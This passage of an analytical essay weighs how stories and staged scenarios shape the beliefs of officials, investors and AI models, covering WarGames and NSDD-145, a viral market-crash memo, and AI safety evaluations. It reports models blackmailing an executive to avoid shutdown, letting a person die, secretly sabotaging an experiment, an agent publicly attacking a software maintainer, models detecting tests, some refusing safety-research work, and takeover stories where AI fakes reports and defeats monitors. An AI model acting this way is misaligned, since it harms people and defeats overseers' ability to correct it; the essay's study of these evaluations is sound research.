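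About a third of the favorable comments in the satellite experiment described discovering how much of daily life depends on satellites. If those dependencies are real, the change in attitude corrected for something people had overlooked. But Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't ask participants how likely they thought an attack was. Anyone who came away thinking an attack was more likely would have made a mistake, because the system wrote the attack into the story regardless of its real probability.

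Tests of false claims are easier to judge. Mental illness isn't contagious, so a reader who becomes less sure of that has moved away from the truth. The murder story is a middle case because crime statistics exist, but Green and Brock didn't compare their readers' answers with them. Absorbed readers may have ended up nearer the true frequency or further from it. Any who ended up nearer did so by luck, because one murder was almost no evidence of the rate.

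Nobody has statistics on AI takeovers to check a reader's estimate of the risk against, so an increase in that estimate has to be judged by the reason for it. As with Tetlock's experts, the increase is a correction if the scenario showed the reader a route to disaster they had overlooked, and a mistake if it only made disaster easier to imagine.

Experiments on AI have mostly used headlines and articles to measure attitudes and concern. The evidence on closeness comes from research on topics other than AI. There is least evidence on how stories change the probability people give to an AI takeover, which is the effect that critics of *AI 2027* worry about most.

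A better experiment would ask for that probability before and after reading. One group would read a sound takeover scenario, and a second would read an equally gripping version whose plot depends on something impossible, such as an AI escaping over a network connection it doesn't have. A third would read the steps of the sound scenario as a plain list. If both stories raised the estimates equally and the list didn't change them, the storytelling would be responsible. If the list raised them as much as the sound story did and the flawed story didn't raise them, readers would be responding to the argument.

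## Recorded cases of stories moving officials and investors

Researchers can't randomly assign presidents or fund managers to watch films or read scenarios, so the evidence about them consists of case reports in which a powerful person saw or read a story and then acted. The most useful reports rest on records from the time and include other influences that favored the same action. They also show whether the story led anyone to investigate a question about the real world or whether people acted on the story without checking.

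### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new computer games causes trouble by dialing into the military's computer. President Ronald Reagan saw the film soon after its release. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan* reports that on June 8, 1983, he described the plot to cabinet members and congressmen. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"

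In an extract published by Barnes & Noble from his book *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. Months of memos, working groups and studies followed, and on September 17, 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on computer security.

Reagan had asked whether an outsider could break into the military's most sensitive computers. People who knew those computers could answer him, and they could have said no. In Kaplan's account, nobody checked the film's other idea, a computer that can't tell a game from a war. The break-in was also better informed than most film plots, because the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had warned in 1967 about the security of shared computers.

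A weakness in the checking was that the man who confirmed the problem had close ties to the agency that gained power from the resulting directive. Kaplan (2016) reports that Vessey gave the question to Donald Latham, a former National Security Agency (NSA) analyst who was the Pentagon's liaison to the agency. Latham then became the main author of the directive, which put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including private ones. His answer wasn't necessarily wrong, but someone else might have proposed a different solution. Congress disliked the directive, and Representative Jack Brooks got a law passed that overrode it.

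The government was already worried about related problems. In November 1983, while the studies were still going on, Reagan signed another directive ordering better protection for officials' communications against foreign interception (FAS, *NSDD-113 on Security of Government Communications*). A directive on computers would probably have come eventually without *WarGames*, and the film may mainly have brought it forward.

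### Reagan and *The Day After*

On October 10, 1983, Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. In *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983), he wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". His reaction was that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

Some writers credit the film with turning Reagan toward arms control and the 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union. Reagan's diary entry is good evidence of how he felt because he wrote it the same day, but it doesn't record a change of policy. He already believed in deterrence, and Gizmodo argues that he thought the film confirmed his tough approach to the Soviets. About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on November 20, and Secretary of State George Shultz went on the air right afterward to defend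 the administration's policy.

Reagan doesn't seem to have asked anyone to check anything this time. He already knew that nuclear weapons destroy cities, so the film probably made the danger feel closer without telling him anything new. Two days before the broadcast, Vessey and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger briefed him on the plans for nuclear war, according to his diary entry for November 18. Anyone who credits the film with his later policy has to separate its effect from that of the briefing.

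### Biden and the Entity

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. That day, *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Early in the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

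Two days later, Fortune (2023) quoted the same remark and wrote that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Reed hadn't said that, and his joke only makes sense if Biden was already concerned.

Boak and O'Brien describe several other influences. The cabinet and Biden's science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Labor and civil rights groups were pressing him to address harms AI was already causing. Biden discussed AI with civil society advocates in San Francisco in June, a month before the film opened. Boak and O'Brien link the order's rules on labeling AI-generated content to the fakes, but link none of its rules to the film.

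The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) shows little sign of the film's influence. It begins with fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security. The closest it comes to the Entity is a definition that covers models able to evade human control through deception. AI researchers had warned about such models for years, so the definition could easily have been included without the film. There is no record of the film prompting anyone to check anything, or of anyone using it in place of checking.

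### Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. A few days later Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance in Rome. Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper but hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

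I doubt that Vice President Vance's answer shows *AI 2027* to have been either a success or a failure. American officials had worried about technological competition with China for years, and he could easily have said the same thing without reading the scenario. Some people saw the answer as a success for *AI 2027* because he treated a pause as conceivable, while others saw it as a failure because he turned at once to the race with China.

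There is also no decision by Vice President Vance that the scenario could explain. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might translate into policy. That September, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted his unease about some uses of AI with the administration's support for deregulation and data centers. The only recorded evidence of the scenario's influence on him is his statement that he had read it.

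### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small financial research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, a scenario written as a memo dated June 30, 2028. In the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 stock index has fallen 38% from a peak near 8,000 in October 2026. Companies have replaced office workers with AI and spent the savings on more AI, which lets them cut more jobs. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs too. The memo includes invented news headlines about real companies, such as Mastercard.

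In the preface, Citrini calls this "a scenario, not a prediction". The firm's founder gave the scenario a 10% to 15% probability, according to a summary of his Odd Lots podcast interview, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026).

The S&P 500 fell 1% on Monday. Rennison (2026) wrote in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* that people cited the memo as one factor. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

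Investors had other reasons to sell that day. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) listed President Trump's new tariffs first. According to WDEF's *US stocks drop after Trump ramps up his tariffs*, a new Anthropic tool for finding security flaws was hurting cybersecurity stocks. IBM fell 13%, which *Stock Market Update* attributed to news that Anthropic's model Claude could modernize programs written in COBOL, an old programming language. The index rose 0.8% on Tuesday.

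AI fears had already caused a larger fall without the memo. On February 12, the S&P 500 lost 1.6% as investors sold companies that AI might hurt (Fortune, 2026). That day is an imperfect comparison, though, because another alarming essay, by the AI executive Matt Shumer, was spreading that month. It had 85 million views, according to a later Fortune (2026) article.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measured stock returns over the three trading days centered on February 24. Companies whose revenues AI threatened most directly had the sharpest losses, which suggests that investors weren't selling indiscriminately. This can't isolate the memo's effect, since Anthropic's announcements threatened some of the same companies. A better test would look at companies that were threatened in the memo's scenario but not by the other news. Expedia might be one, because travel booking sites are among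 the first businesses hurt in the memo. Its stock fell 7% on Monday and rose 5% on Tuesday, but one company isn't enough to establish the memo's effect.

Even if the memo caused the whole fall, investors' beliefs may not have changed much. In the memo, the index ends up at about 4,960, which is 28.2% below its actual close on the Friday before publication. If investors otherwise expected prices to stay the same, a fall of 1.04% means that:

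rise in the scenario's probability = 1.04% ÷ 28.2% ≈ 3.7 percentage points

By Tuesday's close, less than 1 point of Monday's fall remained. Investors who had never considered the scenario and now gave it a 10% chance should have valued the index 2.8% lower. Monday's fall was therefore too small for investors who accepted van Geelen's estimate, but too large for those who learned nothing from the memo.

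The economist Paul Krugman pointed out in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo contained no new facts. He compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*. But the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic.

A memo without new facts can still be useful if it points out a connection investors had missed. For example, Citrini notes that many software companies charge customers for each employee who uses the software. If a customer cuts 15% of its staff, it also cancels 15% of its licenses. Anyone can check this in the companies' contracts, whatever they think of the rest of the story.

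Other people checked the memo within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities. Citadel noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. It also argued that replacing so many workers would take far more computing power, and that the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks.

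The job figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Citrini set most of the collapse in 2027. Krugman's objection is more serious because it concerns the mechanism. If AI makes goods cheaper, people have more money to spend on other things, so total demand needn't fall. He thought AI could cause a recession only if the people it hurt had large debts, and he found no evidence that they did. The analyst Paul Kedrosky gave the memo some support by pointing to "Engels' pause", a period of the Industrial Revolution when output per person rose while British wages stagnated.

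Citadel and Krugman treated the story as a set of claims to test, whereas any investor who sold on Monday because the memo was frightening acted on it without testing those claims.

### Stories that nobody recorded

Writers remember a film when a matching decision follows it. According to his diary, Reagan spent part of the afternoon of November 20, the day *The Day After* aired, watching Errol Flynn as Robin Hood, but nobody has looked for effects of *Robin Hood* on his policies. A collection of cases therefore can't show how often powerful people see an alarming story and do nothing.

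Officials and investors may also love a story and ignore its politics. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) discusses technology billionaires, including Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, who say they like Iain M. Banks's left-wing Culture novels. Boucher and McAvan describe these billionaires as right-wing libertarians.

A decision that follows a film may also be a coincidence. Suppose presidents sign computer security directives at random times, on average once every five years. The chance that at least one comes within 15 months of any given film is then:

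1 − e^(−1.25 ÷ 5) ≈ 22%

Judged by timing alone, more than one film in five would seem to have produced a directive even if films had no effect. The evidence for *WarGames* is better, because Kaplan traces Reagan's question through named people to the directive. But even he can't show what would have happened if Reagan had watched something else that weekend. Papers showing how far Latham and others had got with a directive before June 1983 would help answer that.

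### Who gains from the story

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, O'Sullivan makes a political criticism of the people who tell AI stories, arguing that AI companies benefit from the belief that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is inevitable. If the danger is enormous and nobody can stop the technology, the companies building it look like humanity's only protectors. The belief also justifies huge investments and draws attention away from present harms, such as software that controls warehouse workers' movements. O'Sullivan adds that the prediction can help fulfil itself, because money goes to the companies pursuing superintelligence, leaving less for other kinds of AI research.

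One of his examples is Biden's order, which mentions civil rights and labor but places its strictest requirements on the developers of the largest models. This fits his argument, though the fakes that alarmed Biden were a present harm and led to separate rules. The claim about attention can also be tested. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments found no such distraction among ordinary readers, but nobody has run the experiment on officials.

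The usual reply is that a speaker's interest doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI executives would warn of a catastrophe with probability 0.80 if the danger were real and 0.70 if it were not, because warnings are good for business. The likelihood ratio is 1.14, so a warning raises a 5% belief only to 5.7%. The executives' interest justifies giving the warning little weight, but not lowering the belief below 5%. A chipmaker's chief executive who says the fears are nonsense deserves little weight for the same reason. A warning from someone who gives up a well-paid job to make it deserves more weight, since fewer people would do that without believing what they said, though they could still be wrong.

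O'Sullivan mostly avoids treating a motive as a refutation. He says that his proposals, such as giving workers a say over the software that manages them, don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He is less convincing when he says that the fundamental question is who benefits from the belief, not whether it is true. Knowing who benefits helps a government decide whether companies should write their own safety rules. To decide how strict the rules must be, it also has to test what the systems can do.

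## Experiments that stage an imagined future for people and for AI models

Researchers can simulate an imagined future and observe how people or AI models behave in it. They invent the situation, as a novelist would, but they don't write the responses. Such an experiment can therefore be better evidence than a novel, provided that the situation doesn't dictate the responses.

### People in a simulated future

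*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes running controlled experiments on technologies that don't exist yet. Researchers put people in a simulation, vary some feature of the imagined future between groups, and measure what people do as well as what they say. They aim to learn about a technology's effects while governments can still shape it easily.

Their main example is their own paper, "The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles" (2016), for which they asked people to imagine a driverless car that can't avoid a crash and must kill either its passenger or a group of pedestrians. In one survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants rated how likely they were to buy a driverless car on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 59 without regulation, but 21 if the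 law required the car to make such sacrifices. A law meant to save lives could therefore cause more deaths if driverless cars were safer than ordinary cars and the law put people off buying them.

For a later study, the Moral Machine, they collected over 40 million decisions about such crashes from people around the world. The dilemmas varied several features at once, such as the number and age of the victims, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered.

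Rahwan and colleagues describe three ways such experiments can mislead. Participants may not react as real users would, since choosing a victim on a screen is very different from buying a car. The technology may also turn out differently than imagined. Driverless cars first reached the public as taxis, so answers about buying one may be poor evidence of who will ride in them. Society may also change, as it did when COVID-19 made people more willing to accept care robots.

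Researchers can make a simulation more realistic by replacing a written description with pictures, virtual reality or a physical mock-up, which can help with the first problem. In one experiment, people took orders from a robot boss whose decisions came from experimenters watching through cameras. Realism matters partly because participants given a short description fill in the gaps themselves, as readers of a story do, sometimes with ideas from science fiction.

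Realism doesn't solve the other two problems, and a convincing simulation of the wrong technology could mislead people more than a crude one. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that already have at least a small prototype, and moderate effects that appear quickly. For AI, they suggest narrow uses such as medical triage. The advice is sensible, but it excludes most of what people argue about when they discuss an AI takeover.

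They cite the driverless car studies' influence on policy recommendations and laws as evidence that the method is useful. That influence doesn't show that participants predicted their own behavior correctly. A better test would be to compare such survey answers with what people do in cities that now have driverless taxis.

### A blackmail test in an invented company

Researchers can also put an AI model in an invented situation. Using a real model removes some of the guesswork, but the model may never face such a situation outside the experiment.

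In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known case, described by VentureBeat, the model could read and send company email. It learned from the messages that the company would shut it down at 5 p.m. and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair. In one run, Claude threatened to tell Johnson's wife and the board about the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

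Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In one comparison, explicit instructions against such behavior lowered the rate from 96% to 37%.

Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quoted Anthropic's caveats. The researchers had deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace would usually offer other options. In a more extreme version, most models let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived" and said its combination of events was even less likely than the blackmail case. The rates are therefore conditional on a very unusual situation and do not measure how often it would arise.

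The researchers also had Claude assess whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. This might mean that Claude would behave worse in real use than in tests. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion Claude reached, so whatever led it to call the situation real in a given run could also have made blackmail more likely. Asking the question can also affect the answer. When *I must delete the evidence* (2026) asked models whether they were in a test, some treated the question as a sign that they were.

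*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, in which researchers told a Qwen model that the blackmail scenario was real and varied where in the prompt they said so.

| Where the statement appeared | Runs with blackmail, out of 120 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 | 11% |
| In a section reserved for facts | 8 | 7% |
| In the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | 13 | 11% |
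| In the user's message | 20 | 17% |

The statement made no clear difference, and chance could explain the variation. But this model had mentioned being tested in only 5 of 120 runs to begin with, so there was little suspicion to remove. The experiment therefore doesn't settle what the Claude result means.

Telling a model that it is in real use may not stop it from classifying a conversation as a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models told this still did so for between 15% and 55% of conversations.

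### Whether the model is finishing a thriller

The blackmail scenario resembles a thriller, with a secret affair, a deadline and a threatened machine, so a model trained to continue text might produce blackmail because it fits the plot. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argue that researchers often write elaborate fictional scenarios that encourage bad behavior, then report the behavior as a discovery about the model.

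Their title refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Herb Terrace, one of the researchers, studied recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to hurt anyone after the performance.

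They recommend control conditions. If a model hesitates between completing a task and obeying a shutdown order, researchers should also test it on a harmless conflict, such as being told to recommend one dessert and then learning that another is better. Similar hesitation in both cases would suggest that conflicting instructions, rather than a desire to survive, explain the behavior. They don't claim that scheming is impossible.

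An example with invented numbers illustrates how the objection affects the evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would use blackmail in ordinary office work. Suppose also that a model with that tendency would use blackmail in 90% of runs of the thriller, and a model without it would in 80%, because the plot invites it. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125, so seeing blackmail in one run raises the observer's estimate only to about 11%. If the test were an ordinary office scenario with rates of 40% and 4%, the ratio would be 10 and the estimate would rise to about 53%.

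The Claude result is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that Claude recognized the scenario as fiction and played along. If it had, it would probably have blackmailed more often in the runs where it called the situation a test, but it did so much less often. However, a character in a thriller also treats events as real, so Claude could have said the situation was real as part of the story it was continuing.

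Baek and colleagues suggest that models may misbehave because they have picked up on what safety researchers expect to find. The Claude result doesn't fit this explanation well either, since a model performing for researchers should misbehave more when it suspects a test. Baek and colleagues also examined a model's internal activity and concluded that current methods can't distinguish a wish to please researchers from scheming.

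The best reply to the objection is that models in real use also respond to cues. Unlike an actor, who knows when the play is over, a model may receive the same words from a researcher as from a real employee. If those words lead it to write a blackmail message outside a test, an executive would receive a threat, whatever caused the model to write it.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to models that suspect they are being tested. If the task itself makes a model suspicious, the same task should also make it suspicious in real use, so the test can still be a reasonable guide to the model's behavior there. This wouldn't be true if the suspicion came from something found only in the test, such as an obviously fake tool.

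The reply shows that a model could cause real harm by completing a plot, but not that such harm is likely, because few workplaces give a model both evidence of a secret affair and a shutdown deadline at the same time.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of an AI agent putting pressure on a person. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected the agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This makes it harder to dismiss coercion by AI agents as something that happens only in contrived tests, but we can't tell from a single incident how common it is.

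### Tests in more realistic settings

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to make their tests resemble ordinary work. The models they tested acted as research assistants inside an AI company, with tools and instructions copied closely from a real coding product. Another model played the users and simulated the tools' output. Some tasks gave the assistant a chance to sabotage safety research. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage, although two of the Claude models often refused to do the work.

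On ordinary tasks, the models could hardly tell the simulation from records of real use. The best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The sabotage tasks were easier to recognize. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so the contrast with the 96% blackmail rate doesn't show that realism removes bad behavior. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

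Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, trying many simulated workplaces and developing the ones that produced interesting results. In one, a model objects to an experiment that its employer has decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20, while ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. Many models interfered openly and told the team.

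Gemini interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). This difference is much smaller than Claude's, between 6.5% and 55.1%, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate one.

Lynch and colleagues warn against treating their figures as typical rates or as a ranking of models, because they adjusted the scenarios to the models they were testing. Like a novelist looking for a plot, they kept the situations in which something went wrong. The models' responses are still real observations, so they can show that a failure is possible. To estimate how likely it is, researchers would have to choose situations in proportion to how often they occur in real work.

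Making tests realistic may also become harder. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that, of the models it analyzed, the most recent Claude models were the most likely to say they were being tested.

### When models learn from stories about AI

A language model, unlike a chimpanzee or a human actor, has learned much of its behavior by predicting text, including text about AI. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an AI assistant as something like a character in a story that the model generates. Developers train the model to play a helpful character, but its training data also includes many others. Anthropic calls HAL 9000 and the Terminator "concerning baggage" for an AI and suggests adding better role models to the training data.

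In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained versions of a small language model, varying how much of the training text was about AI and whether the AI systems in it behaved well. For two versions, they added documents about AI systems facing difficult choices, which made up about 1% of the text. These included news articles, textbook chapters and research papers as well as science fiction. For another, they removed most text about AI.

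They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown. They based one scenario on a passage in *AI 2027* about an AI designing its successor. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
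| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the increase from 45% to 51% brings the model close to guessing. The added documents had no effect on the other scenarios. The effect of documents about well-behaved AI is much more convincing because it is large and extends to scenarios those documents didn't cover.

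Part of that effect survived further training meant to make the models helpful and safe. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to correct. Adding documents about misaligned AI only toward the end of the initial training, however, left a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

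These experiments tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and training was too expensive for Tice and colleagues to repeat each version and measure how much the results vary by chance. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of fiction. Stories alone, including *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than the documents about difficult choices. One likely reason is that most of a novel isn't about how an AI should behave.

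### What Anthropic said about Claude

Anthropic offered a similar explanation for its blackmail results on May 8, 2026. It said in a post quoted by Dataconomy that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) blamed fiction. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, also pointed to fictional stories online.

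Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more cautious technical account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think gaps in safety training were largely responsible for Claude's behavior in the blackmail test. Most of that training had consisted of conversations, and hardly any had covered a model using tools on its own. They suggest Claude treated the test prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. Their explanation comes close to accepting the plot-completion objection, but treats plot completion as a fault to fix in the model.

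In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This fits the idea that Claude was partly playing another character, one its safety training affected less.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented stories about AI systems that behave well, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Unlike the rewritten novels, many of these stories described the AI's reasons for its decisions, but Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which feature made the stories effective.

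Training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced misbehavior in these tests, but that doesn't prove that stories about badly behaved AI caused it. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma also brought misbehavior close to zero, even though those conversations aren't stories about AI. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical large models with and without fiction about hostile AI, keeping nonfiction about AI in both cases.

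In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) compares the existing fiction to thousands of frightening bedtime stories and asks how people could give models better ones. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't require removing the frightening stories, because adding good examples worked better than removing most text about AI.

### A poor forecast that helps to come true

If stories do affect models in this way, a story can help cause an event without having been evidence that it would happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would use blackmail in 2% of some set of situations if trained without stories about hostile AI, and in 4% if trained with them. Half of the blackmail in the second case would not have happened without the stories, but the stories were no evidence for either figure, because the screenwriters chose hostile machines for their appeal to audiences.

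The stories could also be wrong about the cause. Skynet attacks after becoming self-aware, whereas a model might write a threatening email because its training text described many machines behaving that way. Someone who took *The Terminator* as a forecast would watch for a machine becoming self-aware and could overlook the training data.

Researchers can measure the presence of these stories in a model's training data, even though the plots are invented. If experiments establish how much such text affects a model's behavior, counts of hostile machines in fiction can help predict that behavior.

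## Takeover stories written to work out how a catastrophe could happen

Some AI researchers write takeover stories mainly to test their own arguments. The general claim that a misaligned AI would gain control is easy to accept or reject, but someone who has to write out the events in order must work out who is watching the AI, what they would do, and why it would fail. Defenders of the method say these questions reveal assumptions that the general claim leaves unstated. A story can be useful in this way even if it is improbable or doesn't move its readers.

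### Writing out one claim

For each event in a takeover story, the writer asks who notices it, what those people want and what must already be true for the story to continue. The table gives the answers for an invented story in which the misaligned AI belongs to a company with a close rival.

| Next event | Who notices | What they want | What must already be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI with an unintended goal passes its safety tests | Testers, who see a few odd results | Testers want more time, but managers want to release it before the rival catches up | The tests can't reliably tell this AI from a safe one |
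| The company lets the AI run most of its research | Staff, who can no longer check all the work | Staff want the extra speed | The work is good enough that checking less of it seems worth the risk |
| An employee finds that the AI hid a result | Managers, then officials | Managers want to keep their lead, and officials want proof | The evidence is unclear, or stopping costs more than the people in charge will accept |
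| Governments and other companies come to rely on the AI | Rival developers and the public | Each customer fears falling behind | Nobody else's AI exposes or restrains it |
| People try to take back its authority and fail | Everyone | People want control back | The AI runs something they can't do without or quickly replace |

The original claim was about an AI, but much of the last column is about people and institutions. The writer can also change entries to see how the story changes. If the employee finds clear proof and the rival is two years behind, managers have little reason to continue, and the story probably stops at the third row. This route to a takeover therefore needs unclear evidence or strong pressure to continue, and researchers can ask how likely each is.

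The table doesn't show that any of its premises are true. It also lists only the premises this story needs, and a story with many AI systems or no sudden discovery would need others.

### Vignettes and their critics

In June 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo and Katja Grace organized a two-day online workshop for writing "vignettes", short future histories of AI. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked participants to write a plausible history, criticize the implausible parts of each other's drafts, and revise. One of his sample objections was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views, because the point was to improve whatever they started with.

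AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes the same cycle, which writers repeat until critics stop objecting to the story's realism. The group wanted to check whether abstract views about the future, including hopeful ones as well as predictions of extinction, had any plausible concrete version. The stopping rule can fail, because critics may also stop objecting when they run out of ideas or share the writer's assumptions.

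For his own vignette, *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, then wrote 2023, and so on. He complained that most authors choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it. Writing forward removes that reason to distort events, and it follows the order in which a careful reader would estimate the probability of each step.

At several points, Kokotajlo kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He wrote that the exercise made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". That is useful for a writer to discover, but readers of the finished history can't tell which events the author believed in and which he included only to continue the story, unless he marks them.

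### Christiano's stories of gradual loss

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to replace the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the first half, humanity loses control because machine learning is better at pursuing goals people can measure than goals they care about. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging reports. People notice such problems and improve the measures, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to repair without more AI, which also pursues measurable goals. People may never reach a consensus that things have gone wrong.

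The second half is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would do well in training, because good performance is a way to gain influence, so selecting for good performance wouldn't remove it. Many systems could then fail together during a war or some other crisis, and people might be unable to recover. Christiano wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

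Kokotajlo thought Christiano's stories came close to what he wanted but lacked dates, durations and numbers. Speed matters because people have more chances to repair a system that changes over thirty years than one that changes over three.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) develops the first mechanism in much more detail. In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and defense, and people can now judge their work only by its results. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can make the reports from it look good. People respond by penalizing fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors and adding cameras. These fixes work for years, but they also train the AI systems to make sure nobody sees a report of trouble. Eventually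 the systems seize the sensors, and the reports continue to show no problems.

Writing out the repairs shows that the story's ending depends on people reaching a point where they can't tell a true warning from a false one. In the story, people train watchdog systems to find dangers, but the watchdogs can always produce something frightening, and people stop listening. A reader asked why an inspector AI couldn't earn a reward by exposing the final plan. Christiano answered that the plan would have to be one that people couldn't recognize as harmful even after someone had pointed out the catch. He added that this was one way the story was more pessimistic than he really expected.

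Christiano also said that in the story, aligning AI is harder than he expected, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The change from a slightly strange world to the end takes about three years, at the fast end of his range of 3 to 30. These notes help keep readers from mistaking the story for a forecast.

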